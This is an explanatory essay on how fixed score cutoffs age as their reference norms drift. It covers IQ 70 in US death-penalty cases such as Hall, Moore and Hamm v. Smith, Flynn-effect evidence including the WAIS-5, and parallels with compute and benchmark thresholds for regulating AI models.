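# Fixed score thresholds whose reference ages: IQ cutoffs in law and capability thresholds for AI

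## What does a score cutoff measure, and what can age?

A score cutoff is the point on a scale at which a legal or practical consequence begins. Schools, armies, courts and licensing boards have used cutoffs for generations, and in the 2020s lawmakers and AI companies began using them to decide which AI models need extra safeguards. A number is easy to write into a rule and fairly easy to check. But its meaning depends on a reference, such as the people who took a test when it was new, and that reference can become outdated over decades while the number in the rule stays the same.

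Lawyers and psychologists have argued at length over one cutoff, an IQ of 70. American courts use it to help decide whether a convicted murderer has an intellectual disability and so cannot be executed. The same diagnosis affects schooling, social programmes and medical treatment.

### The IQ scale

A psychologist who gives an IQ test starts with a raw result, roughly a count of correct answers and completed tasks. By itself the count means little. The psychologist turns it into an IQ with the test's norms, a table that the publisher built by giving the test to a sample of people, the reference population. Real tests use separate tables for different ages and combine several subtests, but in essence the conversion is

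$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is the person's raw result, *μ* is the reference population's average and *σ* is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around the average. The 100 and the 15 are conventions. They guarantee that the reference population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, whatever the test contains and however able those people happen to be.

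An IQ of 70 means a score two standard deviations below the average of the norm sample. Justice Anthony Kennedy made this calculation in the majority opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014), because Florida's statute required a performance two or more standard deviations from the mean and the state's courts had interpreted that as a strict cutoff of 70.

If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference population, or one person in 44, scores at or below 70. About 3.1% scores at or below 72, and about 4.8% at or below 75, about twice the share at 70. Joseph Smith, the Alabama prisoner in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), scored 72, and the psychologist who tested him likewise put that score at the 3rd percentile. Because the curve is steep in this range, a shift of a few points in what a score means moves a large fraction of the people near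 the cutoff across it.

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) states that the validity of interpreting a score against a comparison group depends partly on how appropriate that group is. In a 2025 brief to the Court in Smith's case, the American Psychological Association asked for a norm sample that is "contemporary and nationally representative". Publishers can make the sample nationally representative once, when they build the norms, but it stops being contemporary as time passes.

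### Norm-referenced, criterion-referenced and proxy cutoffs

An IQ cutoff of 70 is norm-referenced because it marks a person's standing relative to a group. An AI developer uses the same kind of measure when it reports that a model outscored 90% of the human candidates on an exam. Readers cannot tell from such a figure which questions the person or model can answer.

With a criterion-referenced cutoff, each test taker is compared with a fixed standard instead of with other test takers, according to the Maryland State Department of Education's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*. The driving licence is a legal example, because the examiner checks whether the candidate can steer and stop, regardless of how other candidates perform. Ohio University's glossary of testing terms describes certificates, licences and diplomas as signs of an acceptable level of performance in some domain. The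 AI counterpart is a task that a model either completes or does not, such as breaking into a practice computer network without human help.

Robert Glaser, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, made the case for criterion-referenced testing in 1963. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* recounts that he had tested bomber-crew trainees with norm-referenced methods during the Second World War, and came to ask whether those methods suited a setting where the teaching had worked. Norm-referenced methods rank trainees against one another, so half of them land in the bottom half even if all have learned to do the job.

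With a proxy cutoff, rule-makers use something easy to measure in place of what they want to know. In law, age is a familiar proxy for maturity. American courts may not sentence anyone to death for a crime they committed as a juvenile. For AI, the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

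One cutoff can belong to more than one of these kinds. IQ, for example, is both norm-referenced and a proxy. The American Psychological Association explained that general intelligence can't be observed directly, so testers estimate it from abilities that correlate with it, such as mentally rotating an image, recalling a story or defining words. Psychologists have catalogued about 90 such narrow abilities in eight broad domains, and different IQ tests sample different ones.

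### How a cutoff ages

Below, a cutoff becomes stricter when fewer cases reach the side where the consequence begins, and looser when more do. (A regulator might prefer the opposite usage, since a law that catches fewer models is in one sense a laxer law. The thing to keep track of is who ends up on which side.)

**The reference population changes.** Suppose, for illustration, that people today would average 103 on norms from some years ago. Psychologists call such a rise the Flynn effect. A person two standard deviations below today's average would score 73 on the old norms, above a cutoff of 70. The share of today's population at or below the cutoff would drop from 2.3% to about 1.4%, making the same cutoff roughly two-fifths stricter.

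A high cutoff on the same test becomes looser instead. If a school admits pupils with an IQ of 130 or more, the same 3 points raise the share who qualify from 2.3% to about 3.6%. AI thresholds are mostly high cutoffs too. A developer who compares a model with how human experts performed in some past year is using that year's norms, and if experts have since improved, the model clears the old baseline more easily than it would clear a new one. Criterion-referenced cutoffs avoid this problem because they don't depend on how others perform.

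**The test changes or its questions leak.** If questions leak, test takers can learn the answers, and scores rise without any rise in ability. As with old norms, a cutoff for low scorers then becomes harder to meet, and a cutoff for high scorers becomes easier to meet. Leaks affect criterion-referenced tests as well as norm-referenced ones. An AI model whose training data included the test questions may pass a threshold without having the skill the threshold is meant to indicate.

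Correcting a test's marking key can also change whether a system crosses a threshold. If the key to a 100-question test has 8 wrong answers, a system that answers every question correctly scores 92 and misses a threshold of 95. Once the publisher fixes the key, the same system scores 100 and crosses it. Another problem is saturation, when the best systems all score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. They all cross any threshold below that level, even if they differ in capability.

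Switching to a different test can also change a person's score, even when both tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The American Psychological Association cited research that found variation of up to 10 points between different IQ tests for a quarter of the population. In another study, which compared a brief screening test with a full-length test for children, some individuals' two scores differed by 50 to 63 points. Those cases are extreme, and the Association considers brief tests of limited use for high-stakes decisions, but they show that a person who scores 70 on one test may score differently on another.

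**The proxy stops tracking what it stands for.** Training compute is the clearest case. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given ability with fewer operations, so models below the cutoff come to have the abilities that worried lawmakers. The cutoff has become stricter in terms of ability, because a model must be more capable than before to reach it. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the cutoff, and it begins to cover models that are unremarkable for their day. In that respect it has become looser. Both changes can happen in the same year, so calls to raise the cutoff and calls to lower it can each be reasonable.

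An IQ cutoff can age this way too. If everyday life came to demand more reading, form-filling and planning, people with the same abilities would cope less well, and a score of 74 might come with difficulties that once came with a score of 70.

### Drift and random error

All these changes are forms of drift, which shifts the meaning of everyone's score in the same direction. Random error is separate, and courts have given it far more attention.

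Even with brand-new norms, one person's score varies between sittings. In *Hall* the U.S. Supreme Court listed some reasons, among them the test taker's health, practice from earlier tests, the examiner's demeanour and simple lucky guessing. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented when the Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* without deciding it, defined a person's "true" IQ as the score to expect on average over a long run of repeated, independent testings. The standard error of measurement is the typical spread of single scores around that average. Psychometricians derive it from a test's reliability *r*, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent test and 0 for pure noise:

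$$\text{SEM} = 15\sqrt{1-r}$$

A reliability of 0.96 gives an error of 3 points. Good tests have somewhat smaller errors. The Court in *Hall* had figures of 2.16 points on average for one leading adult test and 2.30 for another.

Smith's score of 72 had a standard error of 3, so one standard error either way gives 69 to 75, the range that appears throughout the opinions in his case. This is a 68% confidence interval. If testers drew such an interval around each of many scores, about 68% of the intervals would contain the true score. The American Psychological Association reported a professional consensus in favour of 95% intervals for important diagnoses. A 95% interval takes 1.96 standard errors either way, which widens Smith's range to 66 to 78, and the cutoff of 70 falls within both ranges.

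Alito criticised the lower courts' use of the 69, pointing out that values near the middle of an interval are more likely than values at its ends. The arithmetic supports this point. Someone whose true score is 70 would score 72 or more about one time in four, compared with about one time in 44 for someone whose true score is 66.

Outdated norms add an error that repeated testing does not remove. Suppose a man who would score 72 against today's population repeatedly takes a test whose norms are 3 points out of date, with no benefit from practice. His scores scatter around 75. The random error in his average shrinks with the square root of the number of sittings, from 3 points for one sitting to 1.3 for five and 0.3 for a hundred, but the average settles on 75 rather than 72. In the technical sense, 75 is his "true" IQ, because that definition takes the norms as given. A confidence interval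 doesn't reveal the error either, because it covers only the scatter of scores on this test with these norms, and it would be just as wide if the norms were thirty years old.

Kennedy came close to this point in *Hall* when he noted that a flawed test, or one that examiners administer in a consistently flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar scores, so consistency alone proves little. An allowance for random error is therefore a poor substitute for current norms. A legislature that accepts scores up to 75 instead of 70 may offset some drift by accident, but the allowance stays at 5 points while the drift keeps growing.

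Arguments about which way a score is likely to err also mix the two problems. Alito, citing the psychiatrist Allen Frances, argued that errors mostly pull scores down (through anxiety, bad sleep or lack of effort) and that there is "no reason why" a score would overestimate someone's intelligence. But old norms can make a score too high, as can practice and lucky guesses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, concurring in the dismissal, relayed the opposite argument from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities: because of regression to the mean, scores bunched far below 100 suggest a true score that is lower still. That seems backwards, because the textbook formula moves the estimate toward the average. For a member of the general population who scores 72 on a test with reliability 0.96, the best estimate is slightly higher, at 100 + 0.96 × (72 − 100), or 73.1. Regression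 to the mean therefore wouldn't explain why Smith's scores were too high, if they were, though out-of-date norms might.

### When a number is still meaningful

A cutoff is meaningful when it still identifies the cases its makers wrote the rule for. A score can be reliable and correctly calculated even when the cutoff no longer does this.

In *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that people with intellectual disability are less culpable because they have a diminished ability to process information, learn from experience, reason and control impulses. The Court also said they are more likely to confess falsely and less able to help their lawyers. An IQ cutoff of 70 is meaningful to the extent that it separates people of whom this is true from everyone else. Even with fresh norms, it makes mistakes in both directions. Justice Kennedy wrote that "intellectual disability is a condition, not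 a number," and cited the standard psychiatric manual for the point that someone who scores above 70 may function no better in daily life than someone with a lower score. If the population's scores rise while the norms stay the same, the cutoff wrongly excludes more people who have the disability and wrongly includes fewer who don't.

A harder question is whether the rule is about rank or ability. Florida's wording, two standard deviations below the mean, describes a rank, while the Court's reasons for sparing intellectually disabled people describe abilities. When the norms are new, both pick out the same people. If the population then becomes better at reasoning, someone who scores 73 on the old norms may now be in the lowest 2.3%, yet he reasons as well as a person who scored 73 when the norms were new and whom the rule did not cover. If rank counts, the old norms wrongly exclude him.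 If ability counts, they may be treating him correctly, and new norms would extend the rule to people its makers left out. If the rise in scores instead comes partly from familiarity with tests, the right standard lies somewhere between the old norms and the new ones.

Drafters of AI thresholds face the same choice. A compute threshold may be meant to cover the leading models of the day, which is a matter of rank, or every model above a fixed level of danger, which is a matter of ability. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, drafters have reason to raise the threshold if they want to cover only the leading models, and to lower it if they want to cover every model above that level of danger.

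## How fast do IQ norms drift, and who crosses the line?

Psychologists can measure the drift of IQ norms fairly directly, because publishers bring out new editions of the same test and build fresh norms for each. A researcher gives one group of people both the old edition and the new one, usually within a few months. If they average higher on the old edition, its norms must be easier to beat. The rate of drift is then

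$$\text{drift per year} = \frac{\text{mean IQ on old edition} - \text{mean IQ on new edition}}{\text{norm year of new edition} - \text{norm year of old edition}}$$

The denominator uses the years when the publisher tested the norm samples, which can be a year or more before the test goes on sale.

Practice makes drift harder to measure, because people do better on an IQ test the second time. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) report in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* that adults under 70 gained 3.7 points when they retook the newest Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) about a month later, more than the norms of most such tests drift in ten years. If everyone took the old edition first, practice would raise their scores on the new one and could hide the drift completely. Researchers therefore give half the group the old edition first and the other half the new one first,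 then average the results from the two orders.

### Where "three points a decade" comes from

James Flynn, the New Zealand political scientist for whom the Flynn effect is named, found it by accident. In *Searching for Justice* (1999), he recalls checking IQ test manuals for correlations with armed-forces tests. The manuals reported none, but they had tables comparing each new edition with its predecessor, and in every comparison the same people had scored higher on the older edition. Children who averaged 100 on the revised Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (the WISC-R, normed in 1972) averaged 108 on the original WISC (normed in 1947 and 1948), a difference of 8 points between norms set about 25 years apart.

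The editor and reader at the first journal Flynn tried thought his evidence was fragmentary. He then set out to find every study in which the same people had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford-Binet tests, and published the results in 1984. With later additions, the collection covered 73 studies and 7,500 people aged 2 to 48. White Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. The gains were roughly steady over the period and occurred at all ages.

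*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled far more data, from 271 samples in 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ, the overall score from a battery of subtests, rose by an average of 0.28 points a year, very close to Flynn's figure. But annual changes varied widely across all studies and kinds of test, from a loss of 0.76 points to a gain of 1.98. For the United States alone, Winter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a slightly slower rise of 0.231 points a year.

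The rate also depends on what a test measures. Pietschnig and Voracek found gains of 0.41 points a year on tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning that needs little prior knowledge) and 0.21 on tests of crystallized intelligence (knowledge such as vocabulary). In Flynn's data, scores rose fastest on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a wordless test of reasoning with patterns. Militaries in the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and Norway gave versions of it to nearly every young man of conscription age, and scores across the four countries rose by about 6 points a decade between 1952 and 1982. Gains were small or nil on the Wechsler subtests closest to schoolwork, such as arithmetic and general information. The figure of three points a decade therefore applies to full-scale scores on the big American test batteries and would be wrong for a matrices or vocabulary test.

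If a cutoff is supposed to track ability rather than rank, it matters whether people became as much more able as the rising scores suggest. Flynn doubted that they had. The psychologist Arthur Jensen claimed that people with IQs of 75 or below tend to be vague about the rules of their favourite sport. If that is right, the Dutch results, taken at face value, would mean that almost 40% of Dutch men in 1952 lacked the capacity to understand football. Flynn's example is persuasive, but it shows only that the gains can't be entirely gains in everyday ability. Pietschnig and Voracek think better education explains part of the rise and a greater willingness to guess explains another, limited part.

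### Twenty years of drift at a cutoff of 70

Suppose norms drift by 0.3 points a year and a psychologist uses a test whose norms are 20 years old. Every score then comes out 20 × 0.3 = 6 points too high. To score 70 on this test, a person has to perform at a level that would earn 64 on current norms, which is 2.4 standard deviations below today's average instead of 2. On a bell curve, 2.28% of people fall below the first line and 0.82% below the second:

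$$\Phi(-2.0) = 0.0228 \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{70-6-100}{15}\right) = \Phi(-2.4) = 0.0082$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. In a school district with 100,000 pupils, current norms would put 2,280 of them at or below 70, and the old norms would put 820 there. The other 1,460 are pupils who would score between 64 and 70 on a current test. Nobody's abilities differ between the two counts.

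Old norms inflate scores less when the population average rises more slowly, and they make scores too low when the average falls. The table applies several rates of change to 20-year-old norms, including a hypothetical decline in the last row.

| Drift per decade | Error in each score after 20 years | Share of today's population at or below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points | 6.0 too high | 0.8% |
| 2.3 points | 4.6 too high | 1.1% |
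| 1.2 points | 2.4 too high | 1.5% |
| none | none | 2.3% |
| −2.0 points | 4.0 too low | 4.2% |

At the fastest of these rates, scores drift 5 points in about 17 years, which cancels the 5-point allowance in a limit of 75. By the time the norms are 20 years old, a limit of 75 covers 1.9% of the population, fewer people than a limit of 70 covers with new norms.

Repeated testing does not remove this error, and can make it harder to spot because an average of several scores looks more precise. Consider a man who would score 70 on current norms and has taken four tests, with norms that were 2, 8, 14 and 20 years old at the time. Drift at 0.3 points a year adds 0.6, 2.4, 4.2 and 6.0 points to his scores, or 3.3 on average. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the average of four has a standard error of 1.5. Ignoring practice effects, his scores should average about 73.3, with a 95%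 interval from 70.4 to 76.2, which just excludes the correct figure of 70. The interval around a single score of 73.3 would have included it.

### Pupils who met a new edition

The WISC-III replaced the WISC-R in 1991, when the old norms were 19 years old. The switch created something close to an experiment on the effects of aging norms in American schools. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003) compared special-education records from 1989 to 1995 for nearly 9,000 children aged 6 to 17 in nine school systems, before and after their schools switched tests.

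Children in the range of mild intellectual disability or just above it scored more than 5 points lower on the new edition of an IQ test than on the old one, according to *Flynn Effect*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com. Publishers had collected the norms for the two editions about 17 years apart, so a drift of 0.3 points a year would produce a drop of 5.1. Among pupils with IQs below 80, those who took the new edition were also more likely to be diagnosed with mental retardation, the term then in use. This is some of the most useful evidence on drift because the children were near the cutoff, whereas most comparisons of editions use groups that average around 100.

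*Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* offers evidence against the possibility that the pupils were getting worse for some other reason, such as poor teaching in special education. It uses records from nine school districts and a different group of pupils. Those who took the WISC-R twice gained very slightly, while those who moved from an older edition to a newer one dropped substantially. If their schooling had been at fault, the first group should have declined too.

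Across a school system, ageing norms make diagnoses rise and fall in a cycle that has little to do with the children. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports Kanaya and her colleagues' finding that rates of mental retardation are lowest near the end of a test's run and rise sharply when a harder edition arrives. The pattern is messier at state level. *Large state-level fluctuations in mental retardation classifications* (2006) links swings in state figures to the introduction of a renormed test, but notes that schools were also under pressure to place fewer children, partly because of concern that minorities were overrepresented in special education. An administrator who looked only at the yearly totals could easily have credited a policy with a fall caused by ageing norms.

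Winter and colleagues explain that federal law requires schools to re-evaluate pupils in special education at least every three years, so those misclassified by old norms take a new edition of the test fairly soon. A child who narrowly failed to qualify has no guarantee of being retested. Winter and colleagues also point to teenagers about to leave school. An adult test with old norms can change their diagnosis from intellectual disability to learning disability, which puts their social security and disability support at risk.

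### The slowdown on the newest adult test

The evidence so far fits a steady drift of 3 points a decade on the Wechsler tests reasonably well, except for the newest adult edition, the WAIS-5. Its publisher collected the norms in 2023 and early 2024, and those for its predecessor, the WAIS-IV, in 2007 and 2008. At 3 points a decade, people who took both tests should have scored 4 or 5 points higher on the WAIS-IV.

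Winter and colleagues calculated the drift from two comparisons in the WAIS-5 manual. In the first, 186 people aged 16 to 90 averaged 101.6 on the WAIS-IV and 99.7 on the WAIS-5, a gap of 1.9 points, or 1.2 points a decade. In the second, 98 sixteen-year-olds averaged 100.4 on the WISC-V, the children's test with norms from 2013, and 99.2 on the WAIS-5, which is also 1.2 points a decade. The same kind of comparison between the two previous adult editions gave 2.6 points a decade.

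A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.0 points a decade for the adult tests. A rate of 2.3 falls outside that interval, and 3 is well outside it. The calculation combines a standard error of about 0.44 points for the gap among the 186 people tested, whose scores on the two tests correlated at 0.92, with roughly 0.33 points for each of the two norm samples of a little over 2,000 people. The study of sixteen-year-olds is much weaker evidence, because its own sample size allows anything from a slight decline to 2.7 points a decade. The exact match between the two studies is therefore partly luck and shouldn't count for much.

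Winter and colleagues raise a rival explanation themselves. The WAIS-5 calculates IQ from 7 subtests, where the WAIS-IV used 10, and gives less weight to working memory and processing speed. Since subtests drift at different rates, changing the mix could change the overall rate. This is a good reason not to assume that the WAIS-5's own norms will age at 1.2 points a decade, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that WAIS-IV scores now run only about 2 points high. Any group that matches today's population will average about 100 on the WAIS-5, whichever subtests the publisher chose, and its average on the WAIS-IV will show how far the population has moved on the old mix. However, the 186 people did not match the population exactly (65% were women, for instance), and the gap would be off if they were unusually good or bad at the subtests whose weight changed.

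The pandemic is harder to account for because it came between the two sets of norms, and two data points cannot show how scores changed in between. Suppose, for illustration, that scores rose by 3 points a decade until 2019 and then fell by 1.5 points. The gap in 2023 would still be about 2 points. But a man who took the WAIS-IV in 2019 would have scored about 3.5 points too high, whereas a steady rise of 1.2 points a decade implies an error of 1.4 points.

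The choice of rate can decide a case. Winter and colleagues describe a death-row prisoner, under the name Jerome D., who scored 80 on the WAIS-IV in 2024 in a state whose limit was 75. At 3 points a decade, the age of the norms accounts for 5 points of his score and he just meets the limit. At 1.2 it accounts for 2 points and he doesn't. (That assumes a court corrects individual scores at all, which psychologists and judges dispute.)

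### Plateaus and reversals

IQ gains had shown signs of slowing well before the WAIS-5. Pietschnig and Voracek found that full-scale scores rose by 0.8 points a decade in the early 20th century, 7.2 in the 1920s, about 3 from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, and 2.3 after that. Scores on crystallized tests rose by only 0.4 points a decade after 1987.

In some countries scores have gone down. The best evidence comes from military test records, because conscription boards test large shares of each generation of young men. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of the research, reports long gains in Denmark followed by a decline from the early 2000s. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. In Norway, gains continued until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply.

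Scores can fall without a fall in ability. An outdated vocabulary test contains words that young people no longer meet, and conscripts who grew up with calculators get less practice at arithmetic. Psychologists check for this by testing for measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability tested in different years get the same results on each part of the test. If they don't, the test now measures something slightly different, and comparing average scores mixes that change with any change in the people. The Nordic review cites a recent study in the Norwegian Armed Forces, which suggests that changes in the test's properties and a growing specialisation of people's abilities may explain the trends better than a change in general intelligence.

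That can't be the explanation everywhere. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found a decline in reasoning with figures among German students on a test that passed an invariance check. Reports for the United States conflict. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian data from 2005 to 2018, cites American results as examples of both slowing gains and reversal.

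The reason Norwegian conscripts now score lower matters less for a cutoff based on rank than for one based on ability. Even if they score lower because the test's words are old, a man who takes it today is at a disadvantage against norms from 1990, and current norms would remove that disadvantage. The reason matters a great deal for a cutoff based on ability, because new norms would put the conscripts' average back at 100 but would not make a test of old-fashioned words a good test of present-day reasoning.

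### Does the rate differ near 70?

Older evidence suggests that the average drift for the whole population roughly applies to people at the bottom of the scale, whom a cutoff of 70 affects. When the publisher compared the WAIS-III and WAIS-IV, 49 adults with mild intellectual disability or borderline scores averaged 68.6 on the older test and 65.5 on the newer. Winter and colleagues put the difference at 2.8 points a decade, compared with 2.6 for the general sample. Pietschnig and Voracek found almost the same gains in healthy people as in patients, many of whom had conditions that lower test scores.

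The main evidence on the other side comes from Platt and colleagues (2019), whose results Winter and colleagues summarise. They studied more than 10,000 Americans aged 13 to 18 on a matrices test. Scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 but fell by 4.9 among those below 70. The trend also varied with age, from a gain of 2.3 points at 13 to a loss of 1.7 at 18. If that pattern held for adults on the Wechsler tests, old norms would make low scores too low, and subtracting points for the age of the norms would increase the error. But the study used one short test of one kind of reasoning, in teenagers, and the drop that Kanaya and her colleagues found in pupils near the cutoff suggests the opposite.

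### The rate the evidence supports now

The best estimate is that American adults who took the WAIS-IV in the early 2020s scored about 2 points too high in total. This estimate comes from a direct comparison with current norms, so it deserves more weight than one made by multiplying 0.3 points a year by the age of the test. But it comes from only one study, of 186 people who averaged about 100. Neither of the WAIS-5 comparisons that Winter and colleagues analysed used a sample chosen for low scores.

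Good evidence still supports a drift of 2.3 to 3 points a decade for older editions of the Wechsler tests, whose norms publishers replaced between the 1970s and 2008. Many of the scores in court files come from those editions, and the WAIS-5 results don't change how far their norms had drifted when people took the tests. Matrices tests and tests from other countries need their own figures, and the figure may now be negative in parts of Europe.

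The current rate for American children is an open question. Winter and colleagues stress that their results do not extend to anyone under 16. They expect a comparison that could settle the question to come with the next edition of the children's test, the WISC-6, which was still in pilot testing when they wrote.

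## How have courts treated IQ scores from old norms?

American courts have dealt with old IQ norms since the early 2000s, when an IQ near 70 became a constitutional reason not to execute someone. The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled several times on how judges should read IQ scores in such cases, but never on how they should treat scores from old norms. Some lower courts require judges to consider evidence that the norms were old, some leave the matter to the judge, and some see no duty to adjust the score. In the cases below, though, the result usually depended more on who decided the facts than on which position the court held.

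### The Supreme Court's rules cover random error

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, bars the execution of intellectually disabled people. It relied heavily on a change in state law. In 1989 only two states with the death penalty had such a ban, and by 2002 another sixteen had adopted one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). The Justices cited clinical definitions that require low intellectual functioning, serious limits in everyday ("adaptive") skills, and onset before age 18, but they left the states to write their own rules.

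Alabama's Supreme Court defined intellectual disability for death penalty cases in *Ex parte Perkins* in 2002. To be exempt from execution, a prisoner must show that he more likely than not has an IQ of 70 or below and substantial deficits in adaptive behaviour, and that both problems appeared before he turned 18. The definition doesn't specify an IQ test or limit how old the test's norms can be.

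Under Florida's cutoff, a prisoner without an IQ score of 70 or below could not present other evidence of disability. Freddie Hall had seven scores in evidence, from 71 to 80, so the state courts considered his claim no further. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may use a cutoff of 70 but must allow for the standard error of measurement. If the margin of error around a score reaches 70, the court must hear evidence about how the person copes in everyday life.

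In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a judge can't narrow the range of error around an IQ score by citing circumstances that may have lowered the score. Moore had scored 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had decided that his real IQ lay in the upper part of that range, partly because he may have been depressed on the day of the test and had a motive to do badly.

Both rulings are about random error, and neither addresses drift in the norms. Suppose a man who would score 70 on current norms scores 76 because his test's norms are 20 years old. A margin of 5 points either way gives a range of 71 to 81, which excludes 70, so *Hall* gives him no right to present other evidence of disability. The commentary *The U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Use of A Bright-Line IQ Score*, published by the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law in 2014, predicted that *Hall* would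 lead to arguments over the Flynn effect because it gave clinical judgment a bigger role. Those arguments had started a decade earlier.

### When a judge must consider old norms

The strongest early ruling for prisoners came from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, where Darick Walker was on death row for killing two men. A federal trial judge had relied on Walker's IQ scores to reject his claim that he was intellectually disabled. In *Walker v. True* (2005), the appeals court sent the case back. According to Casemine's *Fourth Circuit Mandates Evidentiary Hearings for Atkins Claims under Eighth Amendment*, the court held that the judge should not have relied on the scores without considering the Flynn effect and measurement error, and that Walker's evidence, if true, could establish his disability.

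Walker still lost at the hearing, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that result in *Darick Walker v. Loretta Kelly* (2010). A dissenting judge objected that the trial judge had disobeyed the 2005 order and had failed to consider Walker's evidence on how professionals interpret such tests. The majority thought any errors were harmless. A duty to consider evidence is hard to enforce when a judge can consider it and find it unconvincing, and harder when an appeals court will excuse a judge who didn't consider it.

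Some prisoners also sought larger reductions in their scores than an allowance for old norms could provide. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2006) lists several early claims, including that of Percy Walton, who had scored 90 and 77 and argued that the Flynn effect and the margin of error together put him in the range of disability. Even 20 years of drift would lower a score of 90 by only 6 points. The Fourth Circuit ruled against him seven to six in *Percy Levar Walton v. Gene M. Johnson, Director, Virginia Department of Corrections* (2006).

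In the Texas case, the prisoner wanted "another 5-6 points" subtracted for measurement error, on top of an earlier deduction, to reach a range of 69 to 75. That misuses the margin of error, which extends equally in both directions and so, unlike old norms, is no reason to lower the estimate. Judges who saw lawyers make both deductions had some reason to be suspicious of adjusting scores at all.

### When a judge may adjust: the case of Thomas Ferguson

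The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Georgia and Florida, lets the trial judge decide whether to take the Flynn effect into account. In *Thomas v. Allen* (2010), it upheld a finding of intellectual disability by a judge who had done so. In *Thomas Dale Ferguson v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2023), it cited three of its decisions from 2016 to 2020 and said that a factfinder may consider the effect if there is evidence for it but "is not required to".

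In 1997, Ferguson and another man killed a father and his 11-year-old son during a robbery. The jury voted 11 to 1 for life imprisonment, but the judge sentenced him to death, an override Alabama no longer allows. Ferguson had taken seven full IQ tests by 2019, when a federal judge held a hearing on his disability claim. The judge corrected every score for the age of the norms. The Eleventh Circuit reproduced the federal judge's figures. The last column below shows how many years of drift each deduction implies, at 0.3 points a year.

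| Year and test | Score | Score after deduction | Years of drift implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, Stanford-Binet, third edition | 77 | 75.2 | 6 |
| 1985, WISC-R | 71 | 67.7 | 11 |
| 1988, WISC-R | 87 | 82.2 | 16 |
| 1997, WAIS-R | 69 | 64.2 | 16 |
| 2017, WAIS-IV | 77 | 74.3 | 9 |
| 2018, WAIS-IV | 78 | 75.15 | 9.5 |
| 2018, Stanford-Binet, fifth edition | 84 | 79.6 | 14.7 |

The 1985 and 1988 rows can't both be right. Ferguson took the same edition three years apart, but the norms are treated as having aged five years. With norms from 1972, the 1985 score should have been reduced to 67.1. The appeals court noticed mistakes of this kind and corrected one figure itself. The WAIS-IV norms were 10.2 years old in September 2017, so the deduction should have been 3.06 points rather than 2.7. The court still used the trial judge's numbers, because Ferguson had not objected and the differences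 did not affect the outcome. That is probably true here, but a few tenths of a point could matter for someone closer to the cutoff, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

Ferguson scored 85 on the WAIS-IV in 2018, when the State's psychologist, Glen King, gave him the same test that the defence's psychologist had given him five months earlier. The judge subtracted 7 points for the effect of practice because a 2012 study had found that people who retook the test after three or six months gained that much on average. This was more than twice the deduction for old norms on that test.

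The correction for old norms moved only one of Ferguson's scores below the cutoff, the 71 from 1985. The judge discounted both that score and the 69 from 1997, because the school's examiner had noted in 1985 that Ferguson gave up easily, and the psychologist who tested him in 1997 wrote that he had not made a good effort. Ferguson's scores on one edition of the test rose from 71 to 87 in three years, which somewhat supports the judge's decision, since aging norms explain less than a point of that rise.

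That left the score from 2017, with a range of 69.3 to 79.3 after the deduction. The defence's psychologist thought Ferguson was disabled and King thought he wasn't. The judge believed King, and the Eleventh Circuit found this plausible and affirmed. (At the slower drift that direct comparisons of the WAIS-IV and WAIS-5 suggest, the range would not have reached 70 at all.)

*Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard for Determining Intellectual Disability*, a 2024 commentary on the case, raises a further difficulty. Alabama requires low functioning both before 18 and at present, so if courts rely on score cutoffs, a person might qualify on a childhood test but not on an adult test years later. The commentary notes that scores change over time for reasons besides the Flynn effect and practice. Drift could add to the problem, for example if the test's edition changes in between,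 because one score may be based on old norms and the other on new ones.

### Courts that see no duty to adjust

In *Black v. Carpenter* (2017), the Sixth Circuit reviewed a record of ten scores and observed that *Hall* does not require an adjustment for the Flynn effect. The Tenth Circuit had said the same of *Atkins* in *Hooks v. Workman* (2012). Both readings of the Supreme Court's decisions are correct, but they don't settle whether an unadjusted score is a good measure of what a state's definition requires. That question is partly scientific, and psychologists disagree about it.

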